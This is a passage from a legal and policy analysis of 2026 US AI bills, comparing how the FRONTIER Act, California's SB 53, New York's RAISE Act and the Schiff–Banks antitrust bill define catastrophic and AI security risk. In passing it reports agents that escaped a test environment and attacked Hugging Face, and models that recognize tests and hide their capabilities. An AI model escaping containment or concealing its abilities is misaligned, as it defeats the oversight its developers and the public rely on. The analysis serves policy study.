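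OpenAI said that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and said that transparency laws should also hold companies accountable. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible". Weil is not a neutral critic, because he has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability. Still, OpenAI does not explain in its argument why an unenforced plan should be enough to earn such broad protection. The possibility that a single disaster might bankrupt a developer is a reason for insurance or a cap on damages more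 than for removing liability.

Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and it does not appear to have become law.

SB 3444 would have reversed the incentives that companies have under SB 53. A developer that wants to avoid a duty under SB 53 will argue that a risk is not catastrophic, whereas under SB 3444 it would have argued that the harm was large enough to qualify. Developers that claimed an antitrust exemption would have the same incentive as under SB 3444, so they would argue for a broad reading of the definition in court and a narrow one before regulators. Using one definition for both purposes would restrain them a little, because a company that had told a court its joint project concerned a catastrophic risk would find it hard to tell California soon afterward that its model posed none.

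SB 3444 was easier to apply than an antitrust exemption would be, though, because a court would have counted the victims after the event.

### How the FRONTIER Act changes California's definition

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four other members from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a much longer discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the draft's rules for frontier developers drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

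The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold, the single-incident requirement and the three exclusions. The differences in wording are small.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber |
| The model's help with a weapon | "Expert-level assistance" | Assistance "that is not publicly available" |
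| Unsupervised conduct | No meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No meaningful human "oversight or intervention" |
| Theft of weights | An incident only if it results in death or injury | An incident without injury |
| Loss of control | An incident only if it causes death or injury | An incident without injury |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

Dropping "supervision" probably changes little, since it means almost the same as "oversight". The new test for help with weapons could change more. California's "expert-level" test concerns the quality of the help, which a laboratory can measure by comparing a model's answers with a specialist's. The federal test depends on whether the help is "not publicly available". If a model worked out a simple shopping list for one group's improvised laboratory, that help might meet the federal test, because nobody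 has published the list, but fail the Californian one, because working it out takes no expertise.

The federal wording may also reopen a gap that California closed. The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's condition that a rival's chatbot does not count as a public source, but only in its exclusion for public information. Its weapons clause covers help that is "not publicly available", without that condition. If three companies' chatbots all explain how to stabilize a nerve agent, each company could argue that the help is already public. A court might reject that argument because it would make the condition in the exclusion nearly pointless for weapons. Until one did, the doubt would affect the weaknesses that several developers share, which are the best candidates for joint work.

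Adding cyber weapons could bring in the malware attack on a power grid, which SB 53 leaves out because criminals directed it. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", but if the term covers the malware, the attack could qualify once more than 50 patients died or property damage passed $1 billion. Developers that warned each other about criminals using their models to write such malware would have a much better claim to be working on catastrophic risk, unless similar code was already public.

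The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The definition could also cover trivial events, since an employee who opens a file of model weights without permission has gained "unauthorized access". It would work better than SB 53's definition as a limit on information sharing between rivals, because it includes near misses. But the bill sends the reports to the Department of Commerce, and to state attorneys general who ask for them, and allows only officials who need the information to see them. Other developers would see only an anonymous annual summary, starting in 2028.

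On joint testing, the bill keeps SB 53's exclusion for outside evaluation. If a developer deploys a model confidentially for security reasons, the bill also lets it postpone its public report on the model, provided it sends the report to the Commerce Department. This would help in a case where Anthropic lends OpenAI an unreleased model to look for jailbreaks in OpenAI's own models, which New York's amendment made harder.

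### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a report on each new model. A large frontier developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, must also publish a frontier AI framework and hire an outsider each year to check whether it follows it. A very large frontier developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire a licensed auditor, similar to those in SB 813, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

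These figures include affiliates, but the definition of "affiliate" mentions only control through an intermediary. A research venture that OpenAI owned directly might therefore not have to count OpenAI's revenue. This is probably a drafting error.

The licensed auditor's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The precautions meet it if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is an average of 10 deaths a year. If the developer expects the model's medical research to save 200 lives a year, and these are the only effects counted, the benefits outweigh the risk without any safeguards. A model that poses the same danger but only writes advertisements would need strong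 safeguards.

SB 53, by contrast, uses a harm threshold, so the possible attack is a catastrophic risk whatever the model does for medicine, and the developer has to explain how it manages that risk. The FRONTIER Act uses the threshold to identify which risks count, then weighs them against the benefits. Weighing them has some logic, because a society that accepted no risk of disaster would have no chemical industry. But the bill does not explain how to compare lives with money, or whether the developer's own profits count as a benefit. Each auditor proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence, so two auditors could reach different results for the same model. The bill does not expressly require a developer to reach an acceptable level of risk. The developer must respond to the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor must alert Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent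 catastrophic risk.

The balancing test would be a bad way to define which joint work is allowed. If the same jailbreak worked on two companies' models, one company's precautions could pass the test and the other's fail, only because the first company's model is more useful. An auditor's finding that a model's benefits outweighed its risks could also hurt companies that wanted a pacing agreement, since customers would ask why the companies were jointly holding the model back.

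### Orders to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. A company that violates an order could pay up to $10 million per day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

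Benefits are not part of this test. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, and that chance could be present long before any harm was close, so the power may be broader than "imminent" suggests.

A developer that obeys such an order does not need a pacing agreement. But each order applies to one developer and model, so a rival with an equally dangerous model could continue until it received its own order. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and acts "in concert" with the developer in the suspended activity. If Commerce suspended an Anthropic model that OpenAI was helping to test, OpenAI might have to stop too, unless the order made an exception for safety tests.

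No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) confirmed in its July summary. Officials could arguably violate this rule by pressing several developers to pause together, even if the developers were willing.

Anthropic's proposed federal law turns the Californian threshold into a stricter limit on the government. According to a Politico report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the suspension.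 A company whose model posed a danger of 40 deaths would be protected from an order, much as one whose model caused 100 deaths would have been protected from a lawsuit under SB 3444. Unlike SB 3444, Anthropic's draft limits one emergency power and leaves victims' claims alone, as far as the reported terms go.

### Immunity for auditors, and nothing on antitrust

The FRONTIER Act contains one liability shield based on catastrophic risk. It would protect a licensed auditor from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialized in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the bill's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The exception does not cover property losses, so a business whose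 factory was destroyed could not sue the auditor even for wilful misconduct.

The immunity covers losses from the disaster itself, so it would not apply to a lawsuit by a customer who paid too much because developers had agreed to delay their models. It also protects only auditors, which must show that they are independent from the AI industry, so a rival developer could not get a licence and test models under its protection.

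The FRONTIER Act has no clause on antitrust or on collaboration among developers. It creates neither a forum for developers, like the one in an early version of SB 1047, nor working groups like those in SB 813. Like SB 53, it refers to common industry practices but does not protect the meetings where companies might work them out. A separate bill from Schiff and Banks would create an antitrust defence. They also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record.

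### Which state laws would survive?

Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state law on the same subject, could leave SB 53's definition on the statute book with little legal effect. Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have mostly failed or come from the executive branch. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December.

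The FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its Act before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it. The White House has also lobbied states directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February it told the Utah Senate that a bill with SB 53's computing threshold was "unfixable", and the bill died there.

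Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the freeze made it harmful on balance. The July bill was narrower. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

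Those three areas cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require, and the July bar had no end date. The bill does not define "new", which might refer to obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, or to any obligation the federal law does not contain. Under the second interpretation, Illinois could lose any audit rule that went beyond the federal one.

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect the public less than it does. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte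 had not agreed to the changes.

The revision answers the objection that Congress would abolish stronger state rules, but it is not always easy to tell which law is stronger. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. It is less clear whether a rule covering "expert-level assistance" protects the public more than one covering "assistance that is not publicly available", since each covers some help that the other might miss. If both definitions survived, companies that limited a joint project to "catastrophic risk" would have to specify which one they meant. The technology industry has a fair complaint about such differences. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, warned at a December 1 panel about states adopting different definitions, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

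### The Senate proposal and the position in December 2026

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a rival bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms from Reuters, whose sources were mostly anonymous. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

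The negotiators had published no text, so nobody could compare their definition with California's. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the text followed that description, it would leave out malware and models that escape control, which were the dangers in that summer's incidents. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. The same article describes a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, that covers cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape testing environments.

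Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate agenda in January. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic Congress will probably prefer Trahan's revision to the July text, but it will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will serve in the new House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

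As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Companies that want a definition of catastrophic risk that is already in force can use California's. New York's nearly identical definition takes effect on January 1, 2027.

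## The Schiff–Banks bill on sharing AI security risks

On July 23, 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 in the Senate, H.R. 9914 in the House). Its sponsors are Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The bill would let competitors share information about certain AI risks, and even agree to delay their models because of those risks, without violating antitrust law.

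The drafters limited this permission by defining a new term, "covered artificial intelligence security risk" (covered AI security risk for short). They did not use California's term "catastrophic risk", which the FRONTIER Act borrows.

### Six kinds of risk

The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, defines a covered AI security risk as the "potential" for any of six things to happen, at any stage from development to release:

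- Use by a hostile state: a "covered nation", or an organization that it owns, controls or directs, steals, distills, weaponizes, trains or deploys AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security. The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
- Weapons: AI substantially facilitates the development or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
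- Critical infrastructure: AI disrupts or damages it, or makes its operators lose control, and this is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
- Loss of oversight: AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it, such as developers, users, auditors or officials, to monitor, control or shut it down.
- Self-improvement: AI improves the capabilities of AI autonomously, or substantially facilitates this, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
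- Unauthorized access: AI is vulnerable to access that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above, or that benefits a covered nation or happens under its direction or control.

The sponsors argue for the bill mainly by citing distillation, which the state laws do not treat as a harm. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the sponsors' summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

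The category for hostile states may be hard to apply to such labs. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, has said the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. If Anthropic and Google exchanged evidence about Moonshot and a customer sued them, then to rely on this category they would have to prove that the Chinese state owned, controlled or directed Moonshot, and that the threat to national security was significant. The category for unauthorized access is easier to meet. It includes "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill" a model's capabilities, and access "for the benefit of" a covered nation is enough, however small the threat, so the requirement of a significant threat has little effect in distillation cases.

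The loss of oversight category does not require anyone to be hurt. It would cover research into the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and into models that recognize a test and hide what they can do. The free release of a model's weights is a harder case. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot restrict access to the copies or shut them down. Companies that sell access to their models could agree not to release weights and say they were preventing a loss of oversight, but the agreement would also remove free products that compete with their own.

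The bill also adds self-improvement, but only if it creates a substantial risk of another listed harm. An AI system that only makes a model cheaper to run therefore does not pose a covered risk.

### No casualty count or computing threshold

Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the Schiff–Banks definition has no threshold for casualties or damage, no single-incident rule, and no requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It covers a nerve agent attack that could kill at most 40 people, if a model substantially helped with it. It also covers the malware attack on a power grid, even though criminals directed it, and whether or not similar code was already public.

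The definition of artificial intelligence also has no computing threshold and does not depend on a model's size. The bill's official title refers to "frontier model risks", but its operative sections use a broad definition from a 2019 defence law. Two startups could therefore compare tests of a small biology model. Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small, specialized models does not apply to this bill.

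These omissions make the definition more suitable for research. Under SB 1047's wording, companies might have needed a project's results to know whether they were allowed to do the project. The Schiff–Banks bill lists identifying, evaluating and testing a risk among the permitted purposes, so companies that looked for dangerous chemistry knowledge and found none could still be protected. But people could disagree about whether words like "substantially" and "significant" apply even after the event, whereas a judge could have counted deaths.

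The bill still applies to only a narrow range of harms. It does not cover chatbots that encourage self-harm, political manipulation by a domestic campaign, or job losses.

If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, federal law would have two definitions of serious AI risk. A company could tell the Commerce Department that its model posed no catastrophic risk, then tell a court that it had coordinated with rivals to delay the same model because of a covered AI security risk. These statements would not contradict each other, so companies would have one less reason to describe a model's risks consistently.

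### What a company would have to prove

The first part of the exemption allows companies to exchange information or assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff. The second allows them to coordinate or make agreements that delay or otherwise limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. Earlier American laws on AI safety do not exempt these pacing agreements.

If Anthropic and Google shared test results from unreleased models and a customer sued them for triple damages, the companies would have to raise the exemption themselves, because it is an affirmative defence. They would also have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered AI security risk.

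The bill does not define good faith, but it defines "exclusive purpose" less strictly than the words suggest. It allows other purposes that make up "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action". An hour-long call about a jailbreak would probably still qualify if an engineer mentioned a launch date in passing, but it would not qualify if the engineers spent half the call on launch dates.

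This test works poorly when one action serves two purposes, which makes the sponsors' main example one of the harder cases. A company that stops a Chinese lab from copying its model helps national security and also protects its own revenue from a cheaper competitor, and the commercial purpose can't be separated from the security one. A court could treat the revenue as a side effect, or it could read the company's emails to find out what its managers cared about.

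A company that receives information must also use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, if OpenAI described a weakness in its unreleased model to Anthropic, Anthropic might restrict the report to its security team and keep a record of who opened it. If Anthropic's sales staff then used the report to win customers from OpenAI, Anthropic would lose the exemption. This condition applies only to the recipient, so OpenAI would not lose the exemption because of Anthropic's misuse.

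Putting the burden of proof on the companies makes sense, since they know why they acted and their customers do not. But it gives the companies no certainty in advance, because a lawyer who approves a meeting today has to predict how a court will judge colleagues' motives several years later.

### Pacing agreements and the Justice Department

Companies that want to delay or limit their models must first send a written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill doesn't require the department's approval or a waiting period, so companies could pause the same day they send the notice.

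The notice is confidential, and the department may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to seek one. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a notice might describe an unfixed weakness, but the bill does not provide for a public version. Customers and smaller developers might not find out that several companies had agreed to hold back their models, and would then be unlikely to sue.

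The bill also does not limit how long a pause may last or require the restriction to be necessary. The FRONTIER Act's orders and the European exception for useful agreements both have a limit of this kind. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, companies might agree to a year's delay for tests that take a month. A customer could use the extra eleven months as evidence that the companies had another motive, but the length alone would not defeat the exemption.

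The Attorney General can ask a court to stop joint conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption does not prevent an injunction if the companies fail to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to cause "an overall increase" in covered AI security risks, even if their motives were good.

This second ground could defeat many pacing agreements. The Attorney General could argue that a pause by American developers would let Chinese developers catch up, and AI that China develops can be a covered risk. The judge would then have to compare the danger of an untested American model with that of a stronger Chinese one, probably with little evidence about either. Customers could not use this argument to win damages, because the argument removes only the protection against injunctions.

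### Price-fixing and the second part of the exemption

The bill states that its first part, on sharing information and assistance, does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. This list does not apply to the second part, on pacing agreements.

The drafters may have feared that applying the full list to the second part would make it useless. Developers that jointly refuse to sell a dangerous model to the public are doing something close to a boycott, and they could hardly make a pacing agreement if the bill prohibited boycotts. But this does not explain why the ban on price-fixing should apply only to information sharing.

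Suppose three developers agree to charge at least $5,000 a month for models that can write malware, so that fewer criminals can afford them. They notify the Justice Department and describe the agreement as a limit on the "use" of AI. They would probably lose in court, because a higher price also brings in more money and safety would not be their exclusive purpose. But the court would have to examine their motives to decide that. If the list applied to both parts, the court would only have to find that they had fixed a price. Congress could solve this by extending the bans on price-fixing and dividing markets to pacing agreements, leaving out only the ban on boycotts.

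The list could also hinder work against distillation. If Anthropic and OpenAI exchange details of accounts used to copy their models, and each independently decides to close them, the first part protects the exchange. But if they agree to close the accounts, a court might call this a boycott. To be safe, they would have to rely on the second part and notify the Justice Department before acting, while the copying continued.

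The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office does not mention this difference. It lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that "stays illegal", and says that companies must give notice before "any coordinated action", although the bill requires notice only for delays and limits. In describing what companies can do, it mentions sharing information and assistance but not agreements to hold back models, the bill's largest departure from existing law.

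### The Latta amendment

Latta had proposed a similar text a month earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 18, would have added an exemption to the annual defence bill. It has the same two parts as the July bill and most of the same conditions, with some important differences.

| | Latta amendment | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
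| Joint delays | Exempts sharing information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Exempts coordination and agreements to delay |
| Who receives the notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| Distillation | Covered only as unauthorized access | Also covered as an act of a hostile state |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Can qualify through its impact on national economic security | Economic security left out |
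| Self-improvement | Must create a "reasonable risk" of another listed harm | Must create a "substantial risk" |
| How the government can defeat the exemption | By determining that the companies acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | In court, and only as a bar to an injunction |

Under the June text, companies could safely discuss delaying a product but might still have violated antitrust law by agreeing to do so. The amendment also gave them little security, because the Attorney General or the FTC could remove the exemption by finding that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". An agreement to delay a product is anticompetitive almost by definition, so keeping the exemption would have depended on what the agency considered unreasonable.

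Schiff and Banks filed their own amendment to the Senate's defence bill on July 13. Its text in the Congressional Record matches Latta's wording on joint delays, economic security and self-improvement, but requires notice only to the Attorney General. Within the next ten days, therefore, the drafters added the protection for agreements and removed the reference to economic security. The removal would make it harder to bring a failure of payment systems that costs businesses money but endangers nobody under the July bill.

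### The cybersecurity law behind the bill

The bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Lawfare had already suggested as a model for AI. The 2015 Act exempts private companies from antitrust law when, for a "cybersecurity purpose", they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure, or help each other against a cyber threat.

A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a flaw in a program, a method of getting around a security control, or the harm an attack has caused. A cybersecurity purpose is protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. Two banks can therefore tell each other which flaw hackers are using. They cannot use the exemption to discuss what they charge for accounts, because this does not describe a threat. They also cannot use it to exchange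 real details of a flaw in order to win a rival's customers.

Some AI risks fit this law well. For example, Hugging Face could use it to tell other companies how OpenAI's agents broke in. A test showing that a model gives good advice on making nerve agents fits less well, because the danger is to people rather than to an information system. A jailbreak that produces the same advice falls in between, since it gets around a control but leaves the developer's computers unharmed.

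The Schiff–Banks bill relies much more on the purpose of sharing than the 2015 Act does. Its first part covers any information or assistance "relating to" a covered AI security risk, including a rival's release date if relevant, so the bill depends on its stricter test of exclusive purpose to limit what companies can share. The bill also omits two items from the 2015 Act's list of forbidden conduct: exchanging customer lists and exchanging information about future competitive planning. If these bans applied, developers would have trouble sharing the accounts behind a distillation attack or discussing unreleased models. But customer lists and product plans are also the information competitors most often want from each other for anticompetitive reasons.

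Just Security says the Schiff–Banks bill takes an approach similar to that of the 2015 Act. The comparison is fair for the first part of the bill, but the second part has no precedent in the 2015 Act, which does not exempt agreements to delay or limit a product.

Even this bill borrows the definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity", its term for those it protects, from the 2015 Act. The Act's definition covers state antitrust laws only to the extent they are consistent with federal law, so it is unclear whether it covers stricter state laws. The Schiff–Banks bill adds that laws are consistent as long as they do not conflict, which should protect companies better against lawsuits under state law. Neither of the earlier amendments had this clause.

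The borrowed terms come from the 2015 Act, which is about to expire. It was due to end on September 30, 2025, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently until December 11, 2026, in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress in November to keep that provision, as MeriTalk reports. In the Senate, Rand Paul insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the Act lapsed and Congress later passed the Schiff–Banks bill unchanged, a court would probably still give the borrowed terms their old meaning, but copying two definitions into the bill would avoid the question.

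### Arguments over the bill

Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security, make the fullest case for the bill. They had drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. Their practical argument is that a researcher who finds a weakness that also affects other companies' models may need to call those companies the same day, but lawyers cannot easily approve the call because antitrust risk depends on the facts of each case. Official advice often takes months. Startups have even less time for legal reviews, and they are not in the Frontier Model Forum.

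Their second argument is that some safety measures fail unless several companies adopt them. They cite a forthcoming report by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress on releasing new models only to trusted partners at first. If Anthropic did this alone while OpenAI sold a similar model to everyone, Chinese labs could distill OpenAI's model, and Anthropic would have lost sales for nothing. Early access for the government raises the same problem. An executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review before release, and a company might hesitate to offer officials 90 days unless its rivals did too.

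The logic is sound, but how much a joint effort would achieve is uncertain. Schnabel and Crane cite testimony by the Forum's director that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. They also cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the gap in cyber capabilities between closed models and freely downloadable ones shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither figure separates the effect of distillation from that of the labs' own research. A limited release would also have to include every company with a comparable model, and any company that stayed out could gain many customers.

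Google, the Software & Information Industry Association, Encode AI and the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center support the bill. In a statement published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), Google vice president John Connell said the bill would give the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working together on standards and benchmarks. His description is too broad if he meant benchmarks in general, because the exemption would cover a shared test of whether models help with biological weapons, but not one of how well they write advertisements.

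Most of the public criticism concerns antitrust waivers in general. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has called the companies' request for exemptions "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

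The bill partly addresses this criticism because developers of any size can use the exemption. But a limited release could still hurt smaller companies. If the three leading developers agreed to offer their best models only to trusted partners for six months, they would probably choose large banks and software companies. A startup that builds security tools on those models would have to wait while its biggest competitors used them. The startup could sue, but the bill does not require developers to choose partners fairly, and they would win if they proved that their only purpose was to prevent distillation.

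Schnabel and Crane think the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That is reasonable for information sharing, because the bill forbids the worst conduct by name and requires recipients to control what they receive. The safeguards for pacing agreements are weaker because the notice is secret, the list of forbidden conduct does not apply, and a pause can last indefinitely. Congress could pass the information-sharing provisions without the pacing provisions. That would help researchers exchange warnings, but it would not address companies' fear of losing ground if they delay a model alone.

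The definition may also need work, since the bill does not specify what it means to distill a model. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of larger ones, often with permission. A separate bill that Whitesides introduced with Representative Pat Harrigan in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. That definition could help courts, but the Schiff–Banks bill would not require them to use it.

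### The defence bill and the end of the session

The sponsors' best chance in 2026 was the annual defence bill, because Congress almost always passes it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill. The public record does not show that the exemption became part of it. The Senate did not vote on the amendment that Schiff and Banks filed on July 13. The next day, a motion to begin debate on the defence bill failed to get the necessary votes, 50–46, after Democrats objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's funding level.

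The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Latta introduced the separate House bill on the exemption the next day, which suggests but does not prove that his June amendment had not made it into the defence bill.

According to Lau and colleagues, the two chambers were still negotiating a final defence bill on December 1, and lawmakers were pressing to add controls on chip exports. The negotiators could still include the antitrust exemption.

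The separate bill has made little visible progress. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Banks was its only co-sponsor in late July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on it. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless it passes before then. Schiff and Whitesides will be in the majority in the new Congress, and Whitesides also co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

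## Seven joint projects tested against the definitions

We can test how well the definitions in these laws and bills would limit joint safety work by applying them to projects that developers might want to run together.

### The definitions side by side

In the table, CBRN is short for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

| | Who acts | By what route | How large | Causal link | What it excludes |
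|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A person or the model | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; comparable grave harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million | Caused or materially enabled | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm without a material contribution |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | A person for weapons, otherwise the model | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or one of four crimes; evading control | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Foreseeable and material risk of a material contribution | Public information; lawful federal activity; harm without a material contribution; falls in share value |
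| First RAISE text | A person for weapons, otherwise the model | CBRN weapon; unsupervised crime | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled, with three more conditions if a person does the harm | Nothing listed |
| EU Act and Code | A person or the model | Any, with four specified risks | "Significant impact" on the EU market | Specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread | Risks that weaker models also pose |
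| FRONTIER bill | A person for weapons, otherwise the model | As SB 53, plus cyber weapons | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Schiff–Banks bill | A hostile state, another person or the model | Six listed risks | No figure | Potential to cause or "substantially facilitate" | Nothing listed |

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a row because their definitions match almost word for word. The only visible difference is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the rule on share values in a separate section.

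All six definitions cover CBRN weapons, and each covers at least some cyberattacks and some cases in which a model acts outside human control. They differ most on whether they cover people using a model as a tool for something other than a CBRN weapon. The clearest case is the malware attack on a power grid, which SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act leave out. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER bill cover it under certain conditions, and the EU Act and the Schiff–Banks bill cover it without requiring a minimum number of victims. Only the EU Act extends to discrimination, democracy and mental health.

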